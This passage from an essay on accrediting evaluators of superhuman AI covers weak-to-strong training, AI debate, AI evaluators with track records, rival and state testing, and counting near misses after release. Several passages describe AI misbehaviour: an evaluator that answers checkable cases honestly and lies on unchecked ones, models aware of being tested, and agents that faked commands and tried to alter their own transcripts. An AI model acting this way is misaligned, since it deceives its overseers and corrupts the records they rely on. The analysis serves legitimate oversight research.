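Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small model label examples, with many mistakes, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two the larger model had closed:

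gap recovered = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on standard language tasks under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, with the help of a technique that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

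The language result is encouraging because it means that a student need not learn all of its supervisor's errors. But Burns and colleagues could calculate the gap only because they had the correct labels. A supervisor who really is weaker than every available system has no ceiling to compare with, and she could not tell whether her student had gone beyond her mistakes or was reproducing them in a form she found convincing. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might be better at imitating human errors than their students were at imitating small models' errors.

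Another approach is to have two strong systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case until the dispute comes down to one small claim that the judge can check. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. A program checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

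Levy's example of a lobbyist who beats an honest scientist in debate because he is the better debater is a serious objection here. But the debaters in such experiments are equally skilled, and genuine quotations give the honest one an advantage, since a dishonest debater can't quote a sentence that isn't in the story. Debate's success depends heavily on having a text like the story to quote from. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

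Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Christiano described a harder problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't show the judge where the reasoning fails, so the dispute never narrows to a claim the judge can check.

### AI evaluators with a record on checkable work

An accreditor could still try to test an AI evaluator on many tasks that people can check, measure how often it is wrong, and then rely on it for tasks that people cannot check. Grandmasters already do something similar when they accept a chess engine's evaluation of positions they don't understand. They have good reason to, because anyone who doubts the evaluation can play the position out against the engine.

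Suppose an AI evaluator gives 300 verdicts that people can check, and all are right. As with 300 planted faults, that puts its error rate below about 1% on tasks like those. The 1% doesn't apply to the tasks people can't check, because the checked verdicts aren't a random sample. The harder a task is, the less likely people are to be able to check it.

An accreditor could reduce this problem in at least two ways. It could have experts spend months checking a few randomly chosen verdicts, including hard ones, and accept a less precise estimate of the error rate. Or it could keep verdicts on file until events show whether they were right. For example, an evaluator might predict that a model will fail in a specific way after working unsupervised for a year. Neither method helps with verdicts that no amount of work or waiting could settle.

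An AI evaluator may also be able to tell when its work will be checked. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw substantial awareness of being evaluated. A dishonest evaluator with that awareness could judge all 300 checkable cases correctly and lie about the rest. Accreditors could try to make the two kinds of case look alike, but this assumes that human testers can fool a system more capable than they are. They could instead use a less capable model from a different developer, which would have less opportunity to deceive, but they would lose some of the ability that made the AI evaluator attractive.

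Some people hope to evaluate these systems in steps, with each trusted evaluator checking a slightly more capable one. If each step is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, all ten steps in a chain are right only about 60% of the time. Outside checks along the way would stop the errors from building up, but people propose this method because such checks are no longer available once systems outperform every human examiner.

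### Agencies, rivals and circles of evaluators

Even a state agency that doesn't understand AI can force a developer to admit evaluators, choose those evaluators itself, and forbid the developer to block their reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has given six METR staff access close to an employee's and lets them publish without approval, except for limited redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compared this to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Unlike those banks, however, Anthropic chose its evaluator.

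The agency faces the same problem when it has to decide who is competent. California's officials must consult the developers' own engineers and safety experts, who can tell them what good evaluators do today but not who will be right about a system that outperforms them all. One argument for a state body is that a government can hire its own testers, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, and have them repeat an evaluator's tests. Repeating the tests catches careless evaluators, but not an error that everybody with the same skills would make.

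Rival developers have the skill and computers to examine a model, and their own models are nearly as capable. They also have a motive to find each other's faults, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's released models and published the results. Rivals are unlikely to get much further, for the reason McCandlish gave for the redactions. METR learned most about Anthropic from the evidence that the company least wants another developer to see. If a rival did get that access and condemned a model, a layperson would be listening to two experts with opposite interests, like Goldman's novice. She could believe the rival if it showed her a failure that others could reproduce, but no demonstration of that kind can prove that a model is sound.

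Evaluators could instead accredit one another, as national accreditation bodies do, but there are few evaluators. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR has been struggling to hire researchers. Many evaluators have also worked for the same companies and read the same papers, and if they follow METR, they will depend on AI analysts too.

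Sharing a tool can make evaluators much more likely to all miss the same fault. Suppose three evaluators each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three use the same AI analyst, and half of each evaluator's misses come from that analyst overlooking the fault, all three miss it about 10% of the time. Defenders of a circle could reply that its members can use analysts from different developers and publish their disagreements. That would help, and a disagreement would show a layperson that somebody was wrong, as it did with the odontologists.

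### Procedure, and results after release

Accrediting only an evaluator's procedure avoids the question of whether its verdicts are right. An assessor doesn't need to outperform an AI system to see whether the evaluator disclosed who paid for the computing, decided how to score cheating before it saw the results, and checked a random sample of the AI analysts' work. Such an assessor would reward conduct like METR's openness about its weaknesses. As with the certifiers of management systems, though, an unsound evaluator could do all of this too, and on the hardest tasks nobody has the answers needed to show that its verdicts are wrong.

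Results after release are the closest equivalent to patients who walk well again. A layperson can see when a model does harm, and she can count how often each evaluator approved a model that later did. But she has to wait for the harm to happen, serious harm is rare, and there are few leading models. If 20 models caused no disaster after release, the chance of a disaster per model could still be as high as 14%, by the same 95% bound used for planted faults. Some disasters would also be too large to accept as a way of finding out which evaluators are reliable.

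Near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In August, according to Mint, Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Before a model went into use, each evaluator could publish an estimate of how often particular kinds of misconduct would occur, and an accreditor could score the estimates a few months later. Evaluators would build a track record without waiting for a catastrophe, and no one would have to judge their methods.

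The accreditor would then have to trust whoever counted the near misses, currently the company and its automated monitors. The agents may also interfere. In the Hugging Face attack they tried hard to find ways to change their own transcripts, and METR estimated that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some faked commands, all of them small experiments as far as it could tell. An outside body could hold a copy of the logs that neither the agents nor the company could alter, but the copy would still include any command that an agent had faked before the system logged it.
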